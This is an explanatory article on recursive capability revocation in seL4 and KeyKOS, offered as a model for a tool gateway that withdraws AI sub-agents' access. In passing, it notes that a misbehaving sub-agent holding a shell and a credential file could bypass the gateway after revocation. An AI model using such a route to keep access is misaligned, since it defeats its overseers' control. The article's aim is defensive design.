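# Recursive revocation in seL4 and KeyKOS as a model for the authority of AI sub-agents

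## What does it mean to revoke everything a sub-agent was given?

Recursive revocation is an operation in some operating systems that control access through capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and permits its holder to use it. For example, a program needs a capability to a file to read it, or even to name it. Recursive revocation starts from one capability and invalidates every other capability derived from it, directly or indirectly.

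A capability is a small record that the operating system stores where programs cannot access it directly. The slides *seL4 Capabilities* (2016) describe the version in seL4, a microkernel (the small privileged core of an operating system). A program in seL4 reaches every object through a capability. Each capability takes up 16 bytes, which hold the object's type and address, some access flags and the capability's place in the kernel's record of which capabilities were derived from which. A program can ask the kernel to use, copy or pass on a capability, but it cannot write one itself.

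AI agents, language models that act through software tools, now raise the same problem of taking access back because they hand work to one another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as task-allocation decisions that also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. Of these three, authority is the one that software can check at each step and withdraw. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) takes authority to mean the resources a party may access and the effects it may produce.

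A *handle* is an AI agent's capability for a tool or resource. All of an agent's tool calls pass through the *tool gateway*, a service that checks the handle at each call and alone holds the real credentials, such as the access token for a code repository. To *derive* a capability is to make a new one from an existing one, with the same rights or fewer. Giving the new one fewer rights is called *attenuation*. For example, a planner that can read and write a repository might derive a handle that can only read it.

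Zhou and Zhang describe several existing systems that, like the gateway, keep service credentials with an intermediary and away from the agent. Revocation works only if the gateway alone holds those credentials. If an agent has a shell on a machine where the repository's key sits in a file, it can bypass the gateway and still reach the repository after its handle is withdrawn.

### How agents hand tools to sub-agents

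Agent products in 2026 routinely spawn sub-agents, and when a sub-agent starts, they set most of what it may use. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the main agent writes a message describing the task, and the sub-agent starts with a fresh context and, by default, most of the main conversation's tools. A definition file can narrow these with an allowlist or a denylist. Sub-agents can spawn their own, down to three layers below the main conversation, and spawning stops while 20 are running. Users can change both limits, and there is no cap on the total over a session. The design is still changing. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gave a fixed limit of five layers.

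Attenuation in Claude Code is fairly coarse. A denylist entry for a single command, such as `git push`, removes the whole shell tool from the sub-agent. The user can block only pushes with a general rule, but that rule also applies to the main agent. For finer control, the user can add a hook, a script that runs before each of the sub-agent's tool calls and can block the call.

Agents usually reach external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. If a sub-agent's definition names an MCP server that the session already uses, the sub-agent shares the parent session's connection. A server that distinguishes callers only by connection therefore treats the parent and sub-agent as one client. Claude Code comes closest to giving a sub-agent a separate handle when the definition instead describes a server of the sub-agent's own, which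 Claude Code connects when the sub-agent starts and disconnects when it finishes.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in much the same way. Its sub-agents inherit the parent's sandbox policy, which limits what their commands can access. They also inherit the parent's MCP servers unless a custom agent's file overrides them. Such a file can also make an agent read-only. In ChatGPT Work, which runs on OpenAI's machines, sub-agents use whatever tools the parent chat has.

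OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, allows five levels of sub-agents by default. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* describes a restriction layer that always denies them certain tools, including those for scheduling and sending messages. *Nested sub-agents and authentication* explains that a child, when it starts, captures the tool policy that applies to the requester. Some child runs keep this snapshot even if someone later changes the policy, although other current restrictions still apply to them. Controls on credentials are looser still, because every agent can fall back on a shared set of login profiles and OpenClaw does not yet support full isolation between agents.

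All three systems can stop a sub-agent, and in OpenClaw, cancelling an agent that coordinates others also cancels everything below it. Stopping an agent differs from revoking its handles because it ends all of the agent's work, including work unrelated to the access in question. The stop may also be temporary. In Claude Code, a sub-agent that the main agent has stopped starts again when the main agent sends it a message, and it keeps the tool set from its first run. A message from one agent also cannot change another's permission settings, so a parent cannot use messages to reduce a running sub-agent's rights.

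The underlying protocols do not fill this gap. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews MCP and Agent2Agent, a protocol for exchanging tasks between agents, and concludes that both improve interoperability but do not establish trustworthy delegation.

### The planner, the coder and the tester

Suppose a planner holds a handle to a code repository, with rights to read, write and merge. It derives a restricted handle for a coder, which can read everything but write to only one branch. The coder derives a handle for a tester, which can only read that branch. A reviewer, which the user started for another purpose, works in the same repository with a handle that did not come from the planner.

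```
repository (the gateway holds the credential)
├── planner: read, write, merge
│   └── coder: read all, write one branch
│       └── tester: read that branch
└── reviewer: read all
```

A gateway that supports revocation properly should meet three demands:

1. The planner can cut off both the coder and the tester.
2. The coder can cut off the tester alone.
3. Neither act disturbs the reviewer.

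The first demand is hard to meet because the planner may not know that the tester exists. The coder created the tester's handle on its own initiative, perhaps an hour after the planner last checked, so the planner can't be expected to list every handle to cancel. It should only have to name the coder's handle, or its own, and the gateway should find the rest. The gateway must do this without the coder's help, since a likely reason for revoking is that the coder has crashed or is misbehaving.

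Under the second demand, an agent working on borrowed authority can revoke what it passed on. The coder can cancel what it gave the tester while keeping its own handle and continuing to work, but it cannot touch the planner's handle or anything the planner gave to other agents. Someone once described almost exactly this case on the seL4 mailing list, with components A, B and C in place of the three agents. In *Support for multiple levels of derived capabilities?*, they asked whether B could revoke C's capability without gaining authority over A's other children. They understood from the manual that seL4 could not do this at the time.

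Changing the repository's access token would revoke the sub-agent's access, but it would also lock out the reviewer, so it does not meet the third demand.

All three demands concern future calls. If the tester has already read the branch, revocation does not erase what it read. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can remain after access to its source is lost.

### Revoking, destroying and reclaiming

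People use "revoke" for several different operations. Shapiro (2005) complained that discussions are often unclear on this point in *Comparing "copy" and "map/unmap"*, a mailing-list post about two ways of passing capabilities between processes. Shapiro defined *revocation* as destroying all capabilities to an object, and *selective revocation* as destroying only some of them, according to some test. Shapiro judged revocation very easy in both designs, but called selective revocation "a pain in the ass in every system, no matter how it is done".

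Revoking everything requires no decision about which capabilities to revoke, so a gateway could refuse all calls to the repository. Selective revocation needs a test, and the system must have kept enough information to apply it. All three demands require selective revocation, with descent as the test. The system revokes a handle if someone derived it, directly or through other handles, from the one that the revoking agent names. Naming the planner's handle revokes the handles of the coder and the tester, while naming the gateway's own capability to the repository would revoke everyone's.

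Destroying the object is a third operation. If someone deletes the repository, every handle to it stops working because the repository no longer exists. This ends the coder's access to the repository, but the planner loses the code too.

| Operation | Planner | Coder | Tester | Reviewer | Repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke everything derived from the planner's handle | keeps access | loses access | loses access | keeps access | remains |
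| Revoke everything derived from the coder's handle | keeps access | keeps access | loses access | keeps access | remains |
| Revoke all handles to the repository | loses access | loses access | loses access | loses access | remains |
| Destroy the repository | loses access | loses access | loses access | loses access | gone |

Reclaiming storage is also a separate matter. A kernel object occupies memory that the system will eventually need for something else. Before reusing that memory, the system has to invalidate any capabilities to the old object. Otherwise a program could keep a capability to the deleted object and use it to reach whatever the kernel put there next.

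A gateway does not usually own the disk that holds a repository, but it does store a record for each handle, and it faces a version of the same hazard if it reuses an old handle's identifier for a new handle. Claude Code already handles a similar problem with agent names. If a newer agent has taken over a name, Claude Code refuses to deliver a message meant for the earlier agent.

### Why copying leaves nothing to revoke by

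The simplest way for the planner to share its access is to send the coder a copy of its handle. Suppose the handle is a long random string with one row in the gateway's table, and the coder sends another copy to the tester. All three agents now make calls with the same string, and the gateway looks up the same row each time. If it deletes that row, all three lose access, including the planner. The gateway can't revoke access for only some of them, because the agents copied the string without involving it and it has no separate record of the coder's access.

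Shapiro compares capabilities with ordinary data. When one process sends another the number 5, the copy has the same standing as the original, and nobody can later recall it. The same is true of capabilities in a system where copying is the basic operation.

The problem also arises in hardware. CHERI is a processor extension that replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities to regions of memory. *Capstone* (2023), which proposes a different hardware design, argues that a program that lends such a capability to an untrusted component can never be sure the component has given it up, because the component may have kept a copy.

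The gateway could check who is calling as well as what string the caller presents, and then refuse the tester while still serving the coder. That may be enough for the second demand, provided that the gateway also knows that the coder has the right to make such a request. It is not enough for the first. To cut off everyone who got access through the coder, the gateway needs to know who they are, and a list of callers' identities does not show who got access through whom. Somebody has to record that when the handover happens, or else arrange the handover so that the information is unnecessary.

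One approach to revocation records each derivation as it happens, so that a revocation can start at any capability and follow the record to every capability derived from it. The other places an intermediary in front of the real capability, gives the recipient a reference only to the intermediary, and destroys the intermediary to end the access.

The best-known example of the first family is seL4, a microkernel of about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009, researchers completed a machine-checked proof that its code meets its formal specification. KeyKOS, a commercial operating system, belongs to the second family. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, reports that KeyKOS went into production use in 1983 and first ran on System/370 mainframes. Shapiro and two colleagues presented its research successor, EROS, in 1999.

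That history matters when reading Shapiro, who also co-wrote the KeyKOS paper and was defending this line of work in 2005. In the post, he admits to a very strong view in favour of plain copying. His reason is that there were 30 years of successful experience with copying and none with applying the alternative to capabilities.

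## Who can revoke whom in seL4?

seL4 keeps its record of derivations in a *capability derivation tree*, and an operation called Revoke deletes everything below a chosen capability. This sounds like exactly what the planner and the coder need. For most kinds of object, though, the tree has only one level of copies. Whoever holds the first capability to an object can revoke every copy of it, but a recipient who passes a copy on cannot revoke that copy.

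### Slots and the operations on them

A program on seL4 keeps its capabilities in tables called CNodes. Each slot in a CNode is either empty or holds one capability. Programs access CNodes through capabilities too, so a program that sets up another program can hold a capability to the other's CNode and put capabilities directly into its slots.

Grosvenor and Walker (2026), in *seL4 Reference Manual*, describe the operations on slots. Six of them matter here:

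| Operation | What it does | Effect on the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | makes a second capability to the same object in another slot | adds a child or a sibling of the source |
| Mint | works like Copy, but can also reduce rights or set a badge | adds a child or a sibling of the source |
| Move | puts the capability in a different slot | none, the capability keeps its position |
| Mutate | works like Move, but can also reduce rights | none, the capability keeps its position |
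| Delete | empties one slot | removes one capability |
| Revoke | deletes everything derived from a capability, but not the capability itself | removes everything below it |

A program can use Mint to copy a capability with reduced rights, which is called attenuation. If the program requests more rights than the source capability has, the kernel gives the copy only the source's rights, without reporting an error. Only some kinds of capability have rights that can be reduced, such as those for memory pages and for *endpoints*, the objects through which programs exchange messages. A thread capability has no such rights, so a copy of it is as powerful as the source.

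Move and Mutate create no new capability. The coder therefore can't escape revocation by shuffling its capability from slot to slot.

### Original and derived capabilities

When a program creates an object, the kernel gives the program the *original* capability to that object, with full rights. A copy of the original is a *derived* capability, and the kernel records it as the original's child. A copy of the derived capability also becomes a child of the original, which makes the two copies siblings.

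Endpoints complicate this a little because their capabilities can carry a *badge*, a number from which the receiver of a message can tell which capability the sender used.

For exact behaviour, Grosvenor and Walker refer readers to the kernel's formal specification. The relevant part, General Dynamics C4 Systems' *CSpace* (2014), defines a test that the kernel applies to every copy. The source becomes the new capability's parent if all of the following hold:

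- The source is an original.
- The source refers to the same object as the new capability, or to untyped memory that contains the object.
- If the source has a badge, the new capability has the same badge and is not itself an original.

If the test fails, the new capability gets the same parent as its source. Under the specification, an ordinary copy does not count as an original, so it cannot have children later. The exceptions are an endpoint capability that has just received its badge, any capability to untyped memory (free memory from which programs make new objects), and a newly issued capability for handling an interrupt.

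The one-level limit comes from these rules about copying, not from Revoke, which deletes all of a capability's descendants. *Accessing CSpace* (General Dynamics C4 Systems, 2014) defines descendants as everything reachable by following links from parent to child any number of times. If the tester's capability were below the coder's in the tree, revoking the coder's would delete the tester's too. But the coder's capability is itself a copy, so when the coder copies it for the tester, the kernel links the tester's capability to the original, and the tree doesn't record that it came through the coder.

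### The manual's example tree

Grosvenor and Walker illustrate the rules with an example. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
untyped memory, whole region                      level 1
├── untyped memory, one part                      level 2
│   └── copy of that untyped capability           level 3
│       ├── original capability to object 1       level 4
│       │   ├── derived capability                level 5
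│       │   └── copy of the derived capability    level 5
│       └── original capability to object 2       level 4
└── untyped memory, another part                  level 2
    └── original endpoint capability, no badge    level 3
        ├── derived capability, no badge          level 4
        └── original capability with a badge      level 4
            ├── derived capability, same badge    level 5
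            └── derived capability, same badge    level 5
```

At the top, a program holds one large region of untyped memory. It has split the region into two parts with the Retype operation, which makes objects out of untyped memory, including smaller pieces of untyped memory. Each part has its own capability on level 2.

Level 3 contains a copy of the capability to one of the parts. A copy of an untyped capability always becomes a child of the capability it was copied from, so this branch can keep getting deeper. The holder of the copy has then made two objects from the memory. Their original capabilities are on level 4, as children of the copy.

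Level 5 holds the derived capabilities to object 1 and is the last level of this branch. A program can copy a level 5 capability as often as it likes, but every copy is also on level 5. When Grosvenor and Walker write that most types of capability "can be derived once", they are describing the number of levels, so a program can still copy a copy.

The endpoint's branch has one extra level. A plain copy of the unbadged original is an ordinary derived capability and cannot have children. A badged capability minted from the unbadged original, however, counts as a new original and can have one level of copies below it. The same applies to notifications, which are objects for sending simple signals.

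### Sending a capability in a message

A program needs access to both parties' slots to use Copy or Mint. Two programs that can only exchange messages can still pass capabilities in them, which is closer to how one agent would give another access. The sender needs a right called Grant on the endpoint that carries the message. The kernel then copies the capability into one of the receiver's slots and applies the same test as before. The new capability becomes a child of the sender's if the sender holds an original, badged or not, and a sibling if the sender holds a derived capability.

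Sending a capability in a message therefore leaves the sender's original in place, and unless the capability is for untyped memory, the receiver gets a derived copy that can't have children. To give the receiver an original, someone with access to the receiver's CNode has to Move the capability there or Mint a badged one directly into a slot. In the specification, a moved capability keeps its original status, its parent and its children.

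A program cannot send the single-use capability for replying to a message, or an untyped capability that already has children. If a program sends a capability through the same endpoint that the capability refers to, the kernel delivers only the badge, because the receiver already has access to that endpoint.

### The planner, the coder and the tester on seL4

If the gateway and the four agents were programs on seL4, the tree would need three levels below the gateway's capability for the gateway, the planner and the coder each to be able to revoke what they passed on. seL4 allows only one such level for ordinary objects and two for endpoints.

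Suppose an ordinary object, a page of memory, holds some of the repository's files. The gateway created the page and holds the original capability to it. It sends copies to the planner and the reviewer, the planner sends one to the coder, and the coder sends one to the tester. All four copies are siblings. If the planner calls Revoke on its capability, nothing happens, because the capability has no children. Only the gateway can revoke anything, and when it does, all four agents lose access at once. This arrangement meets none of the three demands.

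The gateway could Move the original to the planner. The planner could then cut off the coder and the tester, but the reviewer's capability is also a child of that original, so the reviewer would lose access as well. The coder still couldn't revoke anything.

A badged endpoint is a better fit because the gateway is a service that agents call. The gateway holds the unbadged original and mints capabilities with different badges for the planner and the reviewer. How the planner received its capability determines what it can do next.

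If the gateway minted the badged capability directly into the planner's slot, the planner holds a badged original. The copy the planner gives the coder and the copy the coder gives the tester are both children of that original. The planner can revoke both and keep its own access, but the coder cannot revoke the tester's copy. The reviewer is unaffected because its badge is on a separate branch. If the gateway instead minted the capability into its own slot and sent it in a message, the planner has only a copy, and the gateway keeps the power to revoke.

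This arrangement also has a problem with attenuation. The kernel's rights on an endpoint cover sending messages, receiving them and passing on capabilities. They can't express a limit such as "write to one branch", so the gateway would have to enforce it by looking up the badge on each call. But the coder and the tester have the planner's badge, and *Microkernel Construction* (Reusch, Hille and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program can't change or remove a badge once it is set. The gateway would therefore have to give all three agents the same rights to the repository.

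The gateway could avoid this by giving the planner an unbadged copy and letting it mint badges for its own sub-agents. Under the specification's rules, a badged capability that the planner mints this way is an original, even though it sits beside the planner's copy in the tree, not below it. The planner could keep the new original, send a copy to the coder and revoke that copy later. But the planner could then mint any badge, including the reviewer's, so the gateway could no longer rely on badges to identify its callers.

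To revoke the tester, the coder must hold a badged original itself. The gateway can mint one, with a new badge, into the coder's slot. If the coder received the badged capability in a message instead, it would hold only a copy and couldn't revoke the tester. With the original, the coder's copy to the tester is a child of the coder's capability, and the coder can revoke it without affecting anyone else. But the planner can't revoke the coder's capability, because the planner's and coder's capabilities are siblings under the gateway's unbadged original.

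Both agents can revoke only if the planner holds the unbadged original capability and the coder holds a badged capability. Every other capability to the endpoint then descends from the planner's. If the planner calls Revoke on its capability, the reviewer loses access, and so does the gateway, which needs a capability to the endpoint to receive calls.

For untyped memory, the capability derivation tree can be as deep as the chain of agents. The gateway passes an untyped capability to the planner, the planner passes a copy to the coder, and the coder passes one to the tester. Each copy is a child of the one before, so the planner can revoke the coder's and the tester's copies, and the coder can revoke only the tester's.

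These agents, however, are not sharing anything. The kernel doesn't allow a program to copy an untyped capability that already has children, so once the gateway has passed its capability to the planner, it can't pass another copy to the reviewer. It has to split the memory beforehand and give the reviewer a different part. When a program copies an untyped capability, the kernel marks the source as full, so the planner can't create objects in the memory while the coder has it. This works for a resource that one agent lends to another, but not for a repository that a planner, a coder and a reviewer all use at the same time.

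Revoking untyped memory is also much more destructive. Every object that the coder and the tester made in that memory descends from the planner's untyped capability. Revoke deletes all capabilities to these objects, and the kernel destroys an object once the last capability to it is gone. A planner that only wanted to take back access would therefore lose the coder's work too. Destroying the objects lets a program reuse the memory safely. The kernel keeps a marker of how much of the region is in use, and once no capabilities to the old objects remain, it resets the marker to the start of the region and clears the memory.

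| Arrangement | Planner can cut off coder and tester | Coder can cut off tester alone | Reviewer keeps access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary object, gateway holds the original | no | no | no, the gateway can only revoke everyone |
| Ordinary object, planner holds the original | yes | no | no |
| Endpoint, planner holds a badged original | yes | no | yes |
| Endpoint, coder holds a badged original from the gateway | no | yes | yes |
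| Endpoint, planner holds the unbadged original and coder a badged one | yes | yes | not when the planner revokes |
| Untyped memory | yes | yes | yes, but only to different memory |

### Delete and Revoke

Delete empties a single slot and usually does nothing else. But if the slot held the last capability to an object, the kernel also destroys the object. If that object is a thread or a CNode, the kernel first deletes the capabilities stored inside it.

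Deleting a capability does not delete its copies. If the planner set up the coder and holds a capability to its CNode, the planner can delete the coder's capability without the coder's cooperation, which is useful if the coder has crashed. But if the coder has already given the tester a copy, that copy keeps working.

When a program deletes a capability that has children, the children move up to the deleted capability's parent. Revoke depends on this. In Data61's *CSpace_D* (2020), a simpler formal model of the same operations, Revoke picks any descendant, deletes it, and repeats until none are left. If deleting a capability detached its children from the tree, they would no longer count as descendants and Revoke would miss them.

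If the planner deletes its original capability to a page of memory without revoking it first, the coder's and the tester's capabilities move up the derivation tree to sit under the untyped memory from which the page came, and both agents can still use the page. Neither capability is an original, and copying them won't produce one, so no capability to the page can revoke them any more. Whoever holds the untyped memory can still revoke them, but only by destroying the page. A planner that wants to end the other agents' access and its own should therefore call Revoke before Delete.

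Revoke can also stop partway if it deletes the thread performing the revocation or the storage holding the capability from which the revocation started. This would happen to an agent that revoked the memory it was running in. Grosvenor and Walker advise developers to build their systems so that neither case can arise.

### The deeper tree that seL4 dropped

An earlier design would have met all three demands. Elkaduwe's doctoral thesis, *A Principled Approach To Kernel Memory Management* (2010), describes a prototype of seL4 with two operations for passing on a capability. *Mint* always made the new capability a child of its source, with the same rights or fewer, while *imitate* made it a sibling with the same rights. Each capability stored its depth in the tree in seven bits, which limited the tree to 128 levels. Elkaduwe reported that this limit was not a problem in practice.

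With this design, the gateway would mint one capability for the planner and one for the reviewer. The planner would mint one for the coder, and the coder would mint one for the tester. Each could revoke the capabilities it had passed on, and the reviewer would be on a separate branch. The giver could also decide whether to keep control by choosing between *mint* and *imitate*. If the coder used *imitate*, the tester would become its equal, and only the planner and the gateway could revoke the tester's access.

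In 2015, Mark Jones asked in *Support for multiple levels of derived capabilities?* why the current kernel no longer worked this way. Gerwin Klein and Kevin Elphinstone, two of seL4's developers, replied. Elphinstone had supervised Elkaduwe's thesis.

Klein recalled that some kinds of capability had no bits left to store a depth. Elphinstone added that the kernel could therefore have supported only very few levels, and that programs would have hit this limit in unexpected places. The developers found it cleaner to support zero levels or one.

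They also had no use for more levels. Klein said nobody had yet come up with a design that needed deep levels for anything except untyped memory and endpoints, so they made exceptions for those two. They kept one level for everything else, to cover a server that manages capabilities for its clients. Elkaduwe had wanted deeper levels to run a modified version of Linux on seL4, but by 2015 processors had hardware support that did this job better. A chain of agents that each pass on part of their access looks like the kind of design that would need deeper levels.

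Verification was the remaining reason. Elphinstone explained that the kernel had to stop changing at some point so that the team could prove it correct, while Elkaduwe's prototype could keep evolving. The proof examined in Elkaduwe's thesis ran to about 105,000 lines and took roughly eight person-years. Elkaduwe cites the verification team's report that adding a new system call that affected many parts of the kernel required another one and a half to two person-years of proof work.

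Jones had also wondered whether there was a security reason. A program that tries to derive a capability at the maximum depth and fails might learn something it shouldn't, which could open a hidden channel between programs. Jones had no specific attack in mind, and neither developer gave this as a reason.

Klein wrote that the developers were "not particularly happy with this design", which had worked for everything they wanted to do but lacked elegance and regularity. An experimental branch of the kernel already contained a different, "searchable" tree without the restrictions. Replacing such a basic mechanism would have required a lot of new proof work, so the developers were waiting for a pressing reason or for funding. These obstacles matter less to a tool gateway, which can store a few more bytes per handle and has no existing proof to redo.

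The rules are the same eleven years later. Grosvenor and Walker's manual for version 15.0.0, from March 2026, still allows ordinary capabilities one level of derivation, and Reusch and colleagues taught the same derivation tree in a university lecture that June. The seL4 (2026) release notes for version 16.0.0, dated 22 July, list security fixes, support for new hardware and a new proof for one configuration, but no change to derivation, Delete or Revoke.

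## How does seL4 carry out a revocation, and at what cost?

seL4 doesn't store the capability derivation tree as a tree. The kernel keeps capabilities in one long linked list and works out from their order and contents which ones descend from which. To revoke a capability, it deletes the entries that follow it in the list until it reaches one that isn't a descendant. The record takes up half of every capability slot, and a revocation takes longer the more capabilities it has to delete.

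### One list instead of a tree

Listing each capability, then all of its descendants, then its next sibling flattens a tree into a list. The descendants of a capability always form an unbroken run directly after it.

Each entry in seL4's list has two pointers, `mdbPrev` and `mdbNext`, to the previous and next entries. Neither identifies the entry's parent. Indan (2024) wrote on the seL4 mailing list that the kernel decides whether one entry is below another in the tree from the type and data of the capability and its object.

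The order of the entries alone does not show how they are related, because three entries in a row could be a parent, child and grandchild, or a parent with two children. Elkaduwe's prototype stored each entry's depth to distinguish these cases. The current kernel does not store depth. It compares two entries using the same test that decides whether a new copy becomes a child or a sibling. Only an original or untyped capability can have descendants, and the only descendants of a badged original are the copies with its own badge.

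Besides the capabilities themselves, the test needs only one flag per slot, which marks whether the slot's capability is an original. The test can't distinguish a child from a grandchild, but revocation deletes both.

Before the kernel reuses untyped memory, it has to know whether any capabilities to objects in that memory remain. It can find out by looking at the entry directly after the untyped capability, because if any remain, one of them is there. Elkaduwe reports that this check took three memory references in the prototype.

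The kernel also has to detect when it is deleting the last capability to an object. Elkaduwe's design keeps all capabilities to the same object next to each other, so a capability is the last one if both of its neighbours refer to other objects. The kernel therefore doesn't need reference counts, which would be awkward for objects such as page tables that have no room for a counter.

### The revoke loop

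Revoke deletes descendants one at a time, and with the list, the next entry is always a suitable one to delete:

```
revoke(start):
    while start still holds a capability
          and start.next is a descendant of start:
        delete(start.next)
        if an interrupt is waiting:
            stop, and call revoke(start) again later
```

Take the arrangement in which the gateway gives the planner and the reviewer badged originals, and the planner's capability is then copied to the coder and on to the tester. The list could look like this:

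| Entry | Capability | Badge | Original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untyped memory containing the endpoint | none | yes |
| 2 | gateway's endpoint capability | none | yes |
| 3 | planner's endpoint capability | 1 | yes |
| 4 | coder's copy | 1 | no |
| 5 | tester's copy | 1 | no |
| 6 | reviewer's endpoint capability | 2 | yes |

If the planner calls Revoke, the kernel starts at entry 3, the planner's original capability, and looks at entry 4, the coder's. The coder's capability is a copy with the same badge, so the kernel deletes it. The tester's copy now comes directly after the planner's capability, and the kernel deletes it for the same reason. The next entry is the reviewer's, which has a different badge, so the kernel stops.

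If the coder calls Revoke instead, the loop ends immediately. Entry 4 isn't an original, so nothing can be below it, even though the tester's copy comes next.

If the holder of the untyped memory revokes it, the kernel deletes entries 2 to 6 one after another. When it gets to the reviewer's capability, no other entry refers to the endpoint, so it also destroys the endpoint.

To delete an entry, the kernel empties its slot and links the two neighbouring entries to each other. The children of a deleted capability therefore move up the tree. If the planner deletes entry 3 without revoking it first, entries 4 and 5 come directly after the gateway's unbadged original, and the test places them below it. The kernel doesn't update a parent field in either entry.

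Revocation doesn't cancel messages that are already waiting. Under General Dynamics C4 Systems' formal specification, the kernel cancels an endpoint's waiting messages when it deletes the last capability to that endpoint, but not when it deletes one copy among several. The gateway could therefore still receive a request that the coder sent before the revocation. seL4's separate CancelBadgedSends operation cancels waiting messages with a particular badge. In this example, it would also cancel the planner's waiting requests, because the planner and the coder share a badge.

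### Who pays for the record

A slot takes up four machine words, which is 16 bytes on a 32-bit processor and 32 bytes on a 64-bit one. In Elkaduwe's thesis, two words hold the capability and two hold its derivation record. Slots in the current kernel are the same size and still contain two list pointers, so the record takes up about 8 bytes on a 32-bit processor and 16 on a 64-bit one.

Programs supply the memory for these records themselves. A program that needs more slots makes a CNode from its own untyped memory, and every slot in it includes room for a record. Indan adds that some records are in the special slots of thread objects, which programs also create from untyped memory. Designers of capability systems disagree about who should supply the memory for such records, but in seL4 it is whoever provides the slot. Copying a capability can't fail for lack of space to record the copy,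 because the copy needs an empty slot anyway and the slot includes that space.

Empty slots take up as much memory as full ones. On a 64-bit processor, a CNode with 256 slots occupies 8 KiB, half of it for derivation records, even if it holds only two capabilities. Elkaduwe found that a typical client needed between 2 and 16 capabilities. A CNode with 16 slots, which is large enough for such a client, takes up 512 bytes.

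Revocation also requires work outside the kernel, because programs can't read the derivation tree. Grosvenor's *The seL4 Capability System* describes the trouble this caused in about 2013. A program that allocates and frees capabilities has to keep its own record of where they are. That record takes up memory, so the program needs more capabilities, which it then has to record too. Before revoking anything, the program also has to work out which CNodes will end up empty and which parts of its record it can discard.

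Grosvenor spent 18 months on this problem and wrote a constraint solver that had to run without allocating memory. The slides conclude that the kernel's decisions about capabilities were sensible but very hard to program against.

### How long a revocation takes

Elkaduwe timed the prototype on an ARM11 processor running at 532 MHz. On average, revoking a capability with one copy took 510 cycles, and each further copy added 180. Revoking *n* copies therefore took about 330 + 180*n* cycles. The planner would take 690 cycles, or 1.3 microseconds, to revoke the coder's and the tester's copies. Revoking 10,000 copies would take about 3.4 milliseconds.

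Making a copy took 518 cycles, so in a large revocation, deleting each copy took about a third as many cycles as making it. The current kernel tests for descendants differently and runs on faster processors, so these figures are more useful for showing how revocation time grows than for predicting how long it takes today.

The figures also assume that deleting a copy has no other effects. Revoking untyped memory takes longer because the kernel has to destroy the objects in it as well. Elkaduwe measured this for objects that were no longer in use:

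| Object | Cycles for the first object | Cycles for each further object |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | 454 | 204 |
| Page of memory (4 KB) | 452 | 200 |
| Thread | 589 | 341 |
| CNode with 16 empty slots | 867 | 609 |

Each additional copy of a capability to one of these objects again added 180 cycles. Revoking the untyped memory in the six-entry list would take about 1,170 cycles, or 2.2 microseconds.

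CNodes take the most work to delete because the kernel has to check every slot, even if all of them are empty. It also has to delete any capabilities inside, and any of those could be the last one to another object. The number of descendants therefore doesn't limit the work. A capability with a single descendant can take a long time to revoke if that descendant is the last capability to a large, full CNode.

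These timings leave out clearing the memory, which the kernel does only when a program next makes objects from it. In the prototype, creating a 4 KB page took 2,246 cycles, most of them spent initialising it. Creating a piece of untyped memory of the same size, which needs no initialising, took 575 cycles.

The derivation record doesn't slow down the use of a capability. The kernel finds the slot, checks the capability's rights and proceeds. It doesn't need to check for revocation, because revoking a capability removes it from its slot. When the relevant data and code were already in the processor's caches, finding a capability took 19 cycles in a single CNode and 48 in a two-level arrangement. Under a more realistic load from a Linux benchmark, a single-level lookup took at most 24 cycles in 72% of cases.

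Earlier L4 kernels, from which seL4 descends, kept a similar record for memory pages, called the *mapping database*. It tracked which process had passed a page to which other process, so that the first could take it back. Elkaduwe objected that these kernels allocated memory for their internal records as a side effect of other services, which made it hard to tell how much kernel memory a process could use up.

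Elkaduwe also compared the prototype with OKL4, a later L4 kernel that still managed its memory internally. Mapping a page in OKL4, the closest equivalent to copying a capability, took 939 cycles. That figure includes the time taken to change the page tables, so it doesn't measure record-keeping alone. A message between two clients took 217 cycles in OKL4 and 202 in the prototype, while a message between a client and a server took 217 in OKL4 and 232 in the prototype. Looking up a capability for every message therefore made little difference.

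### Interruptions and half-deleted capabilities

A revocation that deletes thousands of capabilities could delay everything else on the processor. To prevent this, seL4 checks for a waiting interrupt at *preemption points* within long operations and, if it finds one, leaves the operation unfinished.

Li (2021) asked on the seL4 mailing list, in *two questions about cteDelete of sel4 kernel 12.0.0*, what finishes a deletion that stops in this way. Klein replied that the calling thread makes the same system call again when it next runs, because it restarts from the same point in its program. Revoke doesn't need to store its progress, because the entries it has already deleted are gone from the list.

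Deleting the last capability to a CNode or a thread can involve many smaller deletions, so the kernel first replaces the capability with a *zombie*, which holds the number of slots still to be emptied. This number starts at 16 for a CNode with 16 slots and at 5 for a thread. The kernel empties the last slot, lowers the number by one and continues with the slot before it. If an interrupt arrives when nine slots remain, the next attempt starts with the ninth. Programs can't copy a zombie, so they can't make new capabilities to an object while the kernel is taking it apart.

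If one of the slots holds the last capability to another CNode, the kernel moves that capability into the second CNode itself, where programs can no longer reach it. The kernel doesn't empty the second CNode completely, because CNodes can hold capabilities to one another, and following them could lead in a circle. The second CNode stays in memory until someone revokes the untyped memory it came from. Klein said this was deliberate, because delete exists to remove authority, and programs that want their memory back should revoke the untyped memory and then reuse it.

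Other threads can run while a revocation is paused. If the kernel has deleted the coder's copy but not yet the tester's, the tester can still use its copy or pass on a new one. The restarted loop will find the new copy, because it also comes after the planner's capability and passes the test. But the planner can't assume that anyone has lost access until Revoke has returned successfully.

Such pauses can also cause security bugs. *A Verified Shared Capability Model* (Boyton, 2009) reports one from an early version of the specification. The kernel checked that a thread had the authority to pass on a capability only when the operation began. If an interrupt paused the operation, another thread could revoke that authority before it resumed, and the transfer would still go through. The team found the bug while trying to prove that the specification matched a simpler security model, and corrected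 it.

Because revocation runs as a loop, it never finishes if it deletes the thread that repeats the call or the storage of the capability it starts from. In both cases the remaining descendants keep working. They are still in the list, so someone who holds a capability further up the tree can revoke them.

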